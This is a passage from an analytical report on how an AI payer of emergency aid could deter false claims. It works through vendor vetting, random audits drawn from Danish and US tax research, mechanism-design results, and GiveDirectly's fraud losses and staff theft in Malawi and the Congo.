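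In the last row, the tenant uses their own name, so the claim costs only the $1 for a story and forged pay stubs. The landlord does not need to collude in the fraud or even know about it.

A vendor who invents clients may gain much more than $14. Suppose the payer trusts the vendors on its list and pays 90% of their claims, and an invented client costs the vendor $1 because a made-up name is enough. Each invented client then earns the vendor 0.9 × $100 − $1 = $89. If getting onto the list costs $5,000 in rent, licences and paperwork, the vendor recovers that with 57 invented clients and profits from each one after that.

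Paying vendors directly therefore concentrates the risk of fraud. If 1,000 claimants use 50 vendors, the payer can inspect 50 businesses instead of 1,000 people, and each business has an address, a licence and a bank account to check. But a vendor with 20 clients can steal $2,000 a round without inventing any clients, 20 times what a single false claimant could.

### What would make a vendor list reliable

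An AI payer should find the vendor in a record the claimant does not control. Property registers list a flat's owner, and licensing boards list clinics. The payer can write to the address on record and pay only into an account in the owner's or clinic's name. This stops a claimant from making up a landlord, although it won't expose a real landlord who colludes.

The payer also needs evidence from someone other than the vendor that the client exists and received the service. In Minnesota's meal programme, the meal counts, lists and invoices all came from people who profited from larger numbers. An AI payer could require each claimant to apply separately and then confirm the repair or appointment. A vendor could fake these confirmations too, and cheaply if software writes them, so the payer should check a few clients using contact details it found elsewhere. Whoever approves the vendors should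 earn a fixed fee, not a share of the payments.

Software is well suited to checking whether a vendor's claims are physically possible. It could have compared a claim of 3,000 children a day with Willmar's population as soon as the claim arrived, or flagged an address that was a parking lot. It could also limit how much a new vendor receives until it has a track record. With a limit of 20 clients a month, a dishonest new vendor would need almost three months to recover its $5,000.

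A deposit also helps, because a vendor that disappears would lose it. Minnesota requires some providers to hold surety bonds, under which an insurer pays if the provider breaks the rules. In the example, a vendor inventing 20 clients would gain $1,780 a month. If it had posted a $10,000 bond and had a one-in-five chance each month of a visit that exposed the fraud, it would lose $2,000 a month on average, more than it gained. But a $10,000 bond may be more than a one-person repair business can afford, and the software has to hire somebody to make the visits.

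Minnesota's experience also suggests rechecking vendors a few at a time. A payer that rechecked its whole list at once would have to rush, and wrongly cutting off one vendor could end help for all of its clients, whereas wrongly doubting a claimant ends help for one person. About 200 people were at risk of losing help when Minnesota wrongly cut off Options Inc.

### People whose vendor is not on the list

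Some people have no vendor that a payer would accept. A subtenant pays cash to the person who holds the lease, a village shop may not take electronic payments, and a new clinic has no track record. A claimant can also lose a vendor. One St. Paul woman relied on two Medicaid services for housing and daily support. The state shut one programme, her other provider left the business, and her $400 monthly rent tripled, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota Medicaid purge*.

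The payer can offer to add a vendor at the claimant's request, but a tenant facing eviction may not have time to wait. ERA solved this by paying the tenant. If the payer can't verify much, though, a fraudster can name a landlord who will never reply and collect the payment, which brings the return back to +$14.

The payer can narrow this gap by looking up the owner itself. It would then pay the tenant only if the owner confirms the tenancy but refuses the money, or if the owner doesn't reply but another record, such as an electricity account, ties the tenant to the flat. Without such a record, it could still pay the break-even $30 in cash. If 20 tenants in 100 have a landlord who won't take part, a strict landlord-only rule leaves those 20 with nothing, even though their need is just as real.

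## Danish tax audits: checking a random sample afterwards

A payer that sends cash to a tenant because the landlord won't cooperate can still check the tenant's story afterwards. It can't afford to check everyone, but random audits give every false claim some chance of being caught. The best experiment on such audits comes from a human-run system, the Danish income tax.

### Income that nobody else reports

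Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed tax returns. In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. Because audits and letters were assigned at random, the researchers could attribute later differences in reporting to them.

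The first-year audits showed that cheating depended heavily on whether someone else also reported the income. Employers report wages to the tax authority, for example, while self-employed people report their own takings. A 2010 version of the paper, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, puts the evasion rate at 0.3% for income reported by a third party and 37% for income reported only by the taxpayer. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall evasion rate works out at about 2%. Nearly nine-tenths of the evasion was in the other 5% of income. Auditors can miss cash that leaves no record, so the true rates are probably higher.

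An earlier audit and a threatening letter each significantly increased self-reported income in the second year. Neither affected income that third parties reported, where there was hardly any cheating left to deter.

Kleven and colleagues also looked at tax rates, since a higher rate makes hiding each krone more profitable. Higher rates increased evasion, but the effect was small compared with the effect on legal tax avoidance. This weakly suggests that smaller payouts alone may not reduce false claims much, though an operator who files hundreds of them probably responds more to profit than a taxpayer with a side job does.

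### How a claimant differs from a taxpayer

Most hardship claims resemble self-reported income because no employer or bank tells the payer whether a kitchen flooded. The payer may have only the claimant's word and photographs. The 37% rate doesn't apply directly to aid claims, because it is a share of income, not of people, but the gap between 0.3% and 37% suggests how much an independent source can reduce false reports.

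Punishing false claims may be harder for an AI payer than it was for the Danish tax authority. The authority knew who each taxpayer was, could fine the people it caught, and would receive another return from most of them the following year. An AI payer may have only a wallet address. It could copy the threatening letter at almost no cost, but the threat would do little to deter someone it can't find.

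Taxpayers also have to guess how likely an audit is, and a letter can change their guess. An operator with a thousand claims would soon learn the real audit rate and treat audits as a business expense.

### How large the penalty has to be

Audits lower the return to a false claim through qF, the chance of catching a paid claim multiplied by what the claimant then loses. In the running example,

R = 0.2 × ($100 − qF) − $6 = $14 − 0.2qF

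The return is zero when qF is $70, so the fewer false claims the audits catch, the more each caught claimant has to lose:

| Share of paid false claims that audits catch | Loss needed if a false claim costs $6 | Loss needed if it costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,400 | $1,800 |
| 10% | $700 | $900 |
| 25% | $280 | $360 |
| 50% | $140 | $180 |
| 70% | $100 | $129 |
| 90% | $78 | $100 |

A payer that can recover only the $100 has to audit more than 70% of paid claims, or more than 90% if a false claim costs $2 to make. This assumes that auditors recognise every false claim they examine and that the payer always gets the money back. If auditors recognise only half, a 10% audit rate catches 5% of false claims, and the loss needed to deter them doubles to $1,400. If the payer also collects from only one in ten of the people it catches, the penalty has to be $14,000.

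Holding the money until the audit is over doesn't reduce the number of audits needed, because a delay also has to stop 70% of false claims to break even. It means the payer doesn't have to recover money from anybody, but genuine recipients have to wait.

Thorough audits are expensive. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an in-person audit costs the IRS $6,418 on average. At that price, auditing a tenth of all $100 payments would cost about $642 per payment, averaged over all payments. Checking a claim about a flooded kitchen is much simpler than checking a tax return. If a phone call and a look at some records cost $20, auditing a tenth of payments would cost $2 per payment.

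Random audits let a payer measure its leakage, even without any penalty. None of the rent relief programmes' published figures measured it. If a payer audits 100 of its 1,000 payments at random and finds 20 false claims, leakage is probably between 12% and 28%. The payer can then lower its cap or pause payments. Auditing only suspicious claims can't provide this estimate, because it leaves out false claims that look normal.

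### When the payer can't fine anyone

Economists call the general problem costly state verification. The payer can find out whether a claim is true, but each check costs something. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, trace the problem to a 1979 paper by Townsend and explain why the timing of a check matters. A liar gets nothing if the payer checks before paying, but already has the benefit if the payer checks afterwards, which limits the punishment. In some models, the payer can take back a fixed part, as when a university revokes some of a scholarship. Dai and colleagues study a payer that can neither take anything back nor impose a fine.

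Their payer gives out one award per round to a fixed group of claimants. In the simplest version of their mechanism:

1. Each claimant reports how much the award is worth to them in that round.
2. The payer gives it to the claimant with the highest report.
3. With a fixed probability, the payer audits the winner.
4. If the audit shows that the winner lied, the payer ignores that claimant in every later round.

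A claimant who lies gains at most one award and risks losing all future ones. Honesty is therefore the better choice whenever the audit probability times the value of the claimant's expected future awards is at least the maximum value of one award. With $100 awards and a 10% audit rate, the claimant must expect at least $1,000 of future aid for this condition to hold. The earlier figure was $700 because making a false claim in that example also costs money.

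A fixed audit rate is higher than necessary for people with a lot to lose and too low for people with little to lose, which includes everyone near the end of the programme. Dai and colleagues therefore propose AdaAudit, which audits winners less often if they can expect many more awards. It estimates this from how often they have won so far, and other claimants can object if they think the estimate is biased.

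The benefit lost by not always choosing the neediest claimant is guaranteed to stay below a fixed limit, however long the programme runs. With ten claimants, the limit equals 100 awards of the highest possible value. The expected number of audits keeps growing as the programme runs, but more and more slowly.

This guarantee depends on the assumptions that the claimants are the same people throughout, that their needs vary independently from round to round, and that at least one claimant's need never falls below a minimum that everyone knows. The basic result also requires audits to reveal the truth, but Dai and colleagues extend it to two kinds of imperfect audit. Finally, the claimants have to settle on a particular pattern of behaviour. The proof shows that this pattern is stable, but not that it is the only stable one.

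The audit formula also implies a very long relationship between the payer and the claimants. If ten claimants win equally often and the minimum need is half the highest possible value, the payer has to audit every winner once fewer than 8,080 rounds remain. At one award a day, that covers the last 22 years of the programme. The proof requires this much auditing, but a real payer could probably manage with less. Still, the model suits a food bank that supplies the same charities for years much better than an agent that helps strangers once.

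### A ban that costs $5 to escape

Exclusion is a weak penalty for anyone who can cheaply come back under another name. A fraudster who uses a new $5 identity for every claim loses nothing when the payer bans an old one. If the fraudster reuses one identity until the payer bans it, each claim costs only $1 for the story and documents and returns $19 on average. Auditing 10% of payments reduces that return by 10 cents, the expected cost of replacing the identity. Auditing every payment would still leave a return of $18. With 10% audits, a replacement identity would have to cost $950 to make these claims unprofitable.

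A ban is harshest for genuine recipients, who have only one identity and so are least able to evade it. A mistaken ban can end all their future aid.

Checking claims afterwards works better when the payer knows who the claimants are and they expect to claim again. The IRS can ban people from claiming the EITC, the tax credit for low-paid workers, for two years if they recklessly disregarded the rules and for ten years if they did so wilfully. *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) reports an average credit of roughly $3,500 in a sample of wage earners. A two-year ban would therefore cost someone receiving that amount about $7,000 if they stayed eligible.

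But many people don't claim year after year. Guyton and colleagues cite a study which found that, among people in a panel who claimed the credit at least once in seven tax years, 30% claimed only once and 11% claimed every year. Emergency aid probably has even fewer regular claimants. Someone who asks for help with a single hospital bill has little to lose from a ban, whether or not the bill is real.

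### Fewer checks than awards

If a payer can delay its awards, it can also make a few checks first. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) considers a payer with a fixed number of identical awards, more applicants than awards and fewer checks than awards. The payer wants to help the applicants with the greatest need, but it can't just choose those who report the greatest need. Someone with little need would get nothing by being honest, but might win an award by exaggerating if they weren't checked.

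Their solution is to give some awards by merit and some by lottery. With three applicants, two awards and one check, for example, the payer could check the applicant who reports the greatest need, give them an award if the report is true, and draw lots between the other two for the second award. An applicant with little need who reports honestly then has a 50% chance of an award. If they exaggerate enough to come first, the payer is certain to check them and they get nothing, so the lottery gives them a reason to tell the truth.

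This simple rule deters lying more strongly than it needs to, so the payer can afford to give more awards by merit. When need is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, the best rule works as follows:

- The two highest reports win if they are above about 0.45.
- A report between about 0.35 and 0.45 wins only if it is the highest.
- The payer checks one of the winners and gives nothing to anyone it catches lying.
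- Any remaining award goes into a lottery for the applicants who have not won.

| Rule for two awards and three applicants | Average total need that the awards meet |
|---|---|
| Lottery for both awards | 1.00 |
| Check the highest report, lottery for the second award | 1.125 |
| Erlanson and Kleiner's best rule | 1.223 |
| Perfect knowledge of everyone's need | 1.25 |

With a single check, the payer gets almost 90% of the way from a pure lottery to perfect knowledge. Erlanson and Kleiner prove that no other rule does better on average under their assumptions. They assume that a check always reveals the truth, applicants' needs are independent of one another, nobody wants more than one award, and the payer sticks to the rule it announced. They also assume that applicants can't know how needy the others are. An applicant who knew that two others had very high needs would expect to lose by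 being honest and would have a reason to lie.

Like the randomised cutoff that Li and Qiu propose, the lottery gives some aid to people with less need. In the three-person example, an applicant who admits to almost no need still wins about 35% of the time, and the payer never checks lottery winners. A fraudster could therefore enter under several invented names and claim very little need under each. The checks would catch exaggerated need but not these invented applicants, so the payer would have to verify that every applicant exists before letting them into the lottery.

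### Calls, visits and letters

Someone still has to decide whether an audited claim is true. The detectors and loan reviewers described earlier failed at this task, but auditors have far fewer cases and more time for each. They can call the hospital on a number from a public directory, ask a neighbour about the flood or visit the flat. The charity GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, makes follow-up calls to recipients.

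Some evidence fades between payment and audit. An auditor who arrives months later may be unable to tell a repaired kitchen from one that never flooded. A software agent can make cheap phone calls soon after payment, but a fraudster can also use software to answer them. Visits are harder to fake, but a person has to make them.

Personal contact may also affect what people do later. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found that face-to-face audits generally improved people's later tax reporting, while audits by mail sometimes made it worse.

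An audit could backfire because someone who gets away with a lie learns that auditors miss things. *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* (2020), which studies random audits in Norway, calls this an approval effect. Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2019), in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?*, found effects in both directions among about 7,500 self-employed Americans. When the audit led to a bill for more tax, people reported 64% more taxable income the next year than they otherwise would have. The audits were not random, so the effect may differ in size for a random sample.

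Boning and colleagues found that people in the US paid more tax for up to 14 years after a random audit. The additional payments were worth $3,258 per audit, about 3.2 times what the audit itself collected. An aid payer would get this benefit only from people who apply again under the same name.

### What audits cost honest people

If most claims are honest, most people selected for a random audit will have made honest claims. Their experience depends largely on whether they have their money during the audit and what happens if they don't reply.

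The IRS's mail audits of EITC claims are a poor model on both counts. Guyton and colleagues studied about 510,000 audits of returns from 2008 to 2015. The IRS chose these returns partly because they looked risky and partly by chance, so the researchers could compare them with similar returns that it didn't audit. An audit starts with a letter that asks for documents, such as a child's birth certificate or school records, within 30 days. The IRS holds the refund until the audit ends, which takes about six months if the person never replies.

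In slightly more than half of the audits, the IRS refused the credit because its letter never arrived or the person didn't answer. It refused the whole credit in more than 90% of all cases. Only 20% to 24% of the audits ended with the IRS accepting the claim or the claimant agreeing in writing to the refusal. For the rest, nobody can say how many people were cheating and how many were confused, had moved or couldn't find their papers.

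Many audited people then stopped claiming the credit. A year later, their claim rate was roughly 30 percentage points below the rate of about 65% among similar people who weren't audited. Some had probably learned that they didn't qualify, but claiming also fell by about 10% among people whose claims the IRS had accepted, according to a rougher comparison. The people whom the IRS was most likely to select were also the most likely to keep claiming. If the IRS selects accurately, the audits discouraged the riskiest claimants least.

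Boning and colleagues estimate that each additional dollar the IRS raises by auditing people with fairly low incomes costs those people $1.40, including the tax they pay and the hassle. For people near the top of the income distribution, the cost is $1.13.

Britain is reviewing claims for Universal Credit, its main benefit for people with low incomes, on a much larger scale. According to the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), the government aims to conduct around 8 million reviews and prevent £6.4 billion of losses by 2027–28, or about £800 per review. The budget for the reviews was £286 million in 2024–25 alone. According to Turn2us' *Managing your Universal Credit (UC) claim*, selected claimants may have to provide documents such as bank statements and take part in a phone interview, but selection doesn't mean they have done anything wrong. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP),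 which runs the benefit, describes the reviews as checks for unreported changes, not fraud investigations. The reviews can also uncover underpayments.

CPAG notes that the department keeps no data on how long it takes to contact people under review. Delays matter most when payments stop in the meantime. In *Risky business*, Stevens describes a separate British team that suspended people's benefits for months after flagging them as a high fraud risk. One member of parliament had heard from 29 constituents whose payments had stopped.

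An AI payer can avoid much of this harm by paying first and continuing to pay during an audit. If an audit costs a genuine recipient $20 in time and paperwork, a 10% audit rate costs genuine recipients an average of $2 each, far less than they would lose under a $25 cap. But if half of the genuine recipients it audits don't reply and the payer bans them, it wrongly excludes 5% of all genuine recipients. The payer should try a second phone number or a visit before treating silence as evidence of fraud.

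## GiveDirectly: what happened when contact with recipients was reduced

Visits and phone calls cost money, so a payer has a reason to make fewer of them. The cash charity GiveDirectly cut personal contact in two programmes and had more trouble with fraud in both. Its *2025 Risk & Ethics Report* (June 2026) is a rare public account of losses in remotely delivered aid. People run both programmes, although software helped choose the recipients in one.

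### How GiveDirectly usually pays people

According to GiveDirectly's *Can I receive funds?*, the charity takes no applications outside some of its US programmes. It mostly picks very poor villages from national survey data and enrols every household or adult there.

GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024), a review by an organisation that evaluates charities, describes the usual steps for a one-off payment of about $1,000 per household:

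1. Staff explain the programme at a village meeting.
2. They go from door to door to take a census, which they compare with local leaders' lists of residents.
3. They register each household, which needs a mobile money account, a way to hold and send money with a phone's SIM card.
4. About a month later, GiveDirectly sends 20% to 30% of the money, and it sends the rest a month after that.
5. Staff call each recipient to ask whether the money arrived, and internal auditors follow up with a random subset.

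Auditors also check the enrolments before the first payment.

When everyone in a village qualifies, people have little reason to invent hardship because it doesn't strengthen their claim. A false claimant has to pretend to live there or to head a household, and neighbours can expose that lie far more easily than a distant donor can disprove a hospital bill. An AI payer that answers appeals from strangers has no neighbours to expose false claims, so its losses are likely to be higher than GiveDirectly's.

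### What the 0.27% loss includes

In 2025 GiveDirectly delivered $146 million to 439,000 people in ten countries and knew of about $394,000 in losses, or 0.27%. The losses include money that goes to impostors (ineligible people who sign up) and money diverted before it reaches the recipient. Unlike many organisations, GiveDirectly also counts theft and bribes after payment, such as when a mobile money agent demands a cut before handing over the cash.

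The loss rate was 0.19% in 2024. GiveDirectly has since changed how it calculates losses and expected the change to raise the rate, so a higher rate may not mean that fraud has become more common. GiveDirectly compares itself with a 5% benchmark for non-profits, but the comparison is weak because the benchmark is an estimate of all fraud, while GiveDirectly counts only the fraud it finds.

According to GiveDirectly's *risks we faced delivering cash in 2025* (2026), its auditors followed up with 17.3% of recipients, or about 76,000 people. If they chose these people at random, found every loss among them and learned of no other losses, the true loss rate would be about 1.6%. In practice, recipients also report losses through a hotline, auditors look harder where they suspect fraud, and some victims say nothing, so the true rate could be higher or lower. A reader of an earlier account by GiveDirectly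 (2021) pointed out that the detected fraud in its figures is only a lower bound.

### Malawi: one meeting instead of two

GiveDirectly used to meet recipients in Malawi twice before paying them, at the census and at registration. In 2025 it tried a "one-touch" model that kept only the census meeting. The share of impostors among people it had enrolled but not yet paid peaked at 9.8% in August. Staff then carried out unplanned extra checks, and the share fell to 0.8%. Impostors made up 1.5% of recipients across all programmes in 2024, according to GiveDirectly's *2024 Risk & Ethics Report* (2025).

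If the checks caused the whole fall, they removed more than nine in ten impostors. In the running example, a check that effective would turn the fraudster's $14 return into a loss of more than $4 per claim.

The checks may also have saved more money than they cost. GiveWell reports that each adult in Malawi receives $550, so removing about 91 impostors from every 1,000 people enrolled saves roughly $50,000. The checks would therefore save money if they cost less than $50 per person enrolled. GiveDirectly has not published what the checks cost or how many eligible people they wrongly removed.

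Some of the improvement might have happened anyway. August was the worst month, and GiveDirectly finds that impostor rates spike during enrolment.

### Congo: choosing people by their phones' movements

In early 2025, fighting in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. Registering them in person would have been slow and dangerous. GiveDirectly instead worked with a phone company and Flowminder, a non-profit that analyses phone data, to find and pay them remotely. Veres, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting mobile money cash transfers for emergency relief using Call Detail Records*, describe the method:

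1. GiveDirectly learns of an attack that may have displaced people.
2. The phone company counts how many subscribers move their usual location from one group of phone masts to another each day. It removes counts below 15 to protect privacy.
3. Flowminder looks for areas with unusually many departures. It excludes areas where the number of active phone cells changed, because a network failure can look like an exodus, and it checks whether other areas had unusually many arrivals.
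4. GiveDirectly compares the results with local reports and approves them.
5. The phone company selects the subscribers who are most likely to have fled and sends GiveDirectly their details.
6. GiveDirectly contacts them, confirms who they are and sends the money to their phones.

People enrol by texting answers to ten questions, according to GiveDirectly's *Cash relief for families displaced by the armed conflict in DRC*. After the first attack, 490 people received $125 each within a week, whereas conventional aid typically takes 100 to 130 days.

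Nobody can get onto the phone company's list by writing an emotional appeal, because selection depends on where phones have already been. A fraudster who knew the exact rules might be able to imitate the right movements, so Veres and colleagues keep some details secret.

The selection seems to have worked fairly well. GiveDirectly's *Research* (2026) summarises an evaluation of the pilot by the American Institutes for Research, in which 91% of recipients said they had recently been displaced. About three-quarters gave a displacement date within a month of the model's estimate. However, recipients had a reason to say they qualified, because they had accepted aid meant for displaced people.

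Even so, the project lost 2.98% of its money in 2025, about 11 times GiveDirectly's overall rate. That is about $9 of the pilot's full $300 payment. The DRC accounted for 44% of the charity's fraud investigations that year, mainly because of thefts in this project. Much of the loss therefore probably fell on people GiveDirectly had chosen correctly, and better detection of false claims would not have protected them.

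### A delay of 30 minutes

For the next version of the project, GiveDirectly delayed payments by 30 minutes to prevent fraud by mobile money agents, the shopkeepers and others who turn a phone balance into cash. It has not explained how the delay would prevent this. The delay may stop an agent who helps someone enrol from taking the money while he still has their phone.

If so, this delay works without any new information about the claimant, unlike the two-week hold on US tax refunds. It also does very little harm to an honest person, even one who needs to buy food that day.

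GiveDirectly added identity checks at the same time. It reports that the measures have reduced losses from theft and bribes, but it is still evaluating them and has not published a new loss rate. Nobody can yet tell how much of the improvement came from the delay.

The identity checks are more of a burden. In the pilot, 53% of recipients got their money within 24 hours of signing up, but people without a SIM card or account in their own name often waited weeks. GiveDirectly reported in March 2026 that it had simplified verification to shorten these waits. The stricter checks against fraud could lengthen them again. People without access to a phone or mobile money may get nothing at all.

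Waiting seems to have harmed families. Those who received the cash sooner were less likely to take children out of school, and six months later they were more likely to have adequate shelter. However, the evaluation did not assign the waits at random, and people without their own SIM card may have been worse off to begin with. A loss of 3% could well be worth accepting if the alternative is aid that arrives three months later.

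Remote contact also makes a genuine offer harder to recognise. Some recipients in the DRC doubted at first that the programme was real. They had reason to be careful, because GiveDirectly received about 985 reports of scams in 2025, nearly all about people impersonating the charity on WhatsApp.

### Why the two programmes are hard to compare

| Programme | Meetings in person before payment | Result | What the figure measures |
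|---|---|---|---|
| All programmes, 2025 | Varied | 0.27% | Money that GiveDirectly knows it lost |
| Malawi, August peak | Census only | 9.8% | Impostors among people enrolled but not yet paid |
| Malawi, after extra checks | Not published | 0.8% | Impostors among people enrolled but not yet paid |
| DRC, displaced people | None | 2.98% | Money that GiveDirectly knows it lost |

GiveDirectly found the impostors in Malawi before it paid them, so the Malawian figures don't measure lost money. The DRC's rate does, but that project took place in a war zone, where theft might have been common even if staff had visited every recipient. GiveDirectly blames reduced contact for the fraud in both countries, which is plausible. But it didn't randomly assign people to more or less contact, so the figures can't show how much fraud one more meeting would have prevented.

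Less contact can also hide losses. In 2024 GiveDirectly paid 28,657 people in Nigeria and Bangladesh entirely remotely and received only two reports of problems. At that year's rate across all its programmes, it would have received about 250. Paul Niehaus, a board member, called the low numbers implausible and a sign of a problem, not a success. To reduce the number of impostors in Nigeria, staff had also increased the verification steps at enrolment from four to six and extended follow-up checks from 30% of recipients to everyone.

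An AI payer that works only online is closer to these remote programmes than to a village census. It would need to contact recipients itself, since a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the money arrived safely.

### Suspicion without proof in Uganda

GiveDirectly's auditors opened 22,038 cases in 2025, about 7,700 of them for suspected impostors. They confirmed 29% of these suspicions overall but only 1.4% in Uganda. Some of the unconfirmed suspects in Uganda may have fooled the auditors, but most were probably genuine recipients. At Uganda's rate, an AI payer that automatically refused all suspects would turn away about 70 unconfirmed ones for each confirmed impostor.

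The harm depends on whether people can get their money during an investigation. The auditors closed 87% of their cases of all kinds within 30 days, so around 2,900 took longer. GiveDirectly has not published how many payments it held up during these investigations.

GiveDirectly's *risks we faced delivering cash in 2024* (2025) says that many impostors need the money as much as recipients do but live just outside the programme's boundary. Others are "queue jumpers", people inside the boundary who try to collect their payment early. The payer loses little by paying them sooner, as long as it doesn't pay them twice. In 2025, in one country, GiveDirectly began treating queue jumpers less severely than fraudsters.

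GiveDirectly also tries to reduce the temptation to cheat. Staff explain the eligibility rules at community meetings, and help desks assist people who were not selected. An AI payer could similarly tell people clearly why they don't qualify and where else they can apply, although a fraudster could use the explanation to write a more convincing claim.

### Staff who controlled every check

GiveDirectly's *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023) describes its worst loss, in which its own staff and outside accomplices stole just under $1.2 million in 2022, or 0.8% of what the charity delivered that year.

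Recipients normally register their SIM cards with independent mobile money agents. In South Kivu province, in the eastern DRC, the nearest agent was often a long and dangerous journey away, so GiveDirectly let its own staff register the cards, which removed an independent check. Some staff registered cards in recipients' names, kept those cards and put different ones in the recipients' phones. When payments began in late August, the money went to the cards the staff had kept.

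A separate audit team and a call centre should have noticed that families weren't getting their money, but the conspirators had recruited local staff in every layer of the system, who suppressed complaints and other evidence. If five checks each miss 20% of frauds independently, only about three frauds in 10,000 get past all five, but every fraud can get through if one group controls all the checks.

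Newly hired auditors found signs of the scheme in January 2023, while checking a different programme that had not yet paid anyone. By then about 1,900 families had lost five months of payments. The conspirators had chosen the most remote villages, where people were unlikely to complain.

GiveDirectly recovered $11,500, about 1% of the loss. It stopped the programme and resumed payments in February 2024, starting with a single village. Some families had borrowed money, expecting to repay it from the aid, according to The African Mirror. GiveDirectly promised to repay the 1,900 families from its own funds. It no longer lets staff register SIM cards without extra controls, and auditors now check each village in the programme before payments start.

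An AI payer can have the same weakness. If it hires one local firm to enrol claimants, visit them and investigate complaints, dishonest staff at that firm could control all the evidence the AI receives. Several copies of one model wouldn't be independent checks either, as Project Vend showed.

Outsiders can also take over a recipient's account. In Malawi in 2024, thieves transferred recipients' mobile money to SIM cards they controlled, which affected 1.9% of the people in those programmes. GiveDirectly got the phone company to block unauthorised swaps.

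Replacing stolen money is also risky for a payer. In 2021 GiveDirectly recovered only about 9% of what recipients had lost, and it generally did not compensate them for the rest. It often lacked evidence of the theft, and it worried that compensation would encourage people to report false losses. In South Kivu, though, the phone company's payment records confirmed that the money had gone elsewhere. An AI payer that replaced stolen aid based only on a recipient's account would give fraudsters a second way to get money, by reporting thefts that never happened.

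### Camp managers who take a share

Some people lose part of their aid after receiving it. In Somali programmes that GiveDirectly did not run, displaced people told investigators that camp managers forced them to hand over up to half of their cash aid. U4's *Aid diversion and corruption in Somalia*, a review from an anti-corruption research centre, describes threats to remove people from the aid list, evict them or have them arrested. The UN-commissioned investigation sampled 55 camps and reportedly found diversion of aid in all of them. The UN has kept the report confidential, so these details come from press coverage of a leak.

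Researchers disagree about whether all of these payments are extortion. Many camps stand on private land, and some researchers regard the payments as rent and a return on the owner's investment. In one example of a 50% charge, 10% of the aid covers rent, 10% covers security, 10% goes to staff of local authorities or aid organisations, and the owner keeps 20% as profit. Some displaced people consider the charge reasonable, while others describe threats against anyone who complains.

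No rule about claimants can prevent a manager from taking part of their money, because the recipients are in real need, use their own names and receive the payments. If he takes half, capping a $100 payment at $25 reduces his share from $50 to $12.50, but it also leaves the family with only $12.50. Paying the landlord directly could send the whole amount to the camp's owner. Follow-up calls may not uncover the problem if recipients fear eviction.

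The managers' power comes partly from controlling who receives aid, since many help draw up the lists. An AI payer that relied on a camp manager to vouch for claimants would give that manager the same power. It could instead register people directly, as GiveDirectly did by text message in the DRC, but managers could still threaten to evict them. In *Foreign Assistance*, testimony to the US Congress, Love-Grayer (2026) also warns that aid is more likely to be diverted when nobody can oversee it in person. The payer would still need someone residents trust, who could ask them privately how much of the money they kept.
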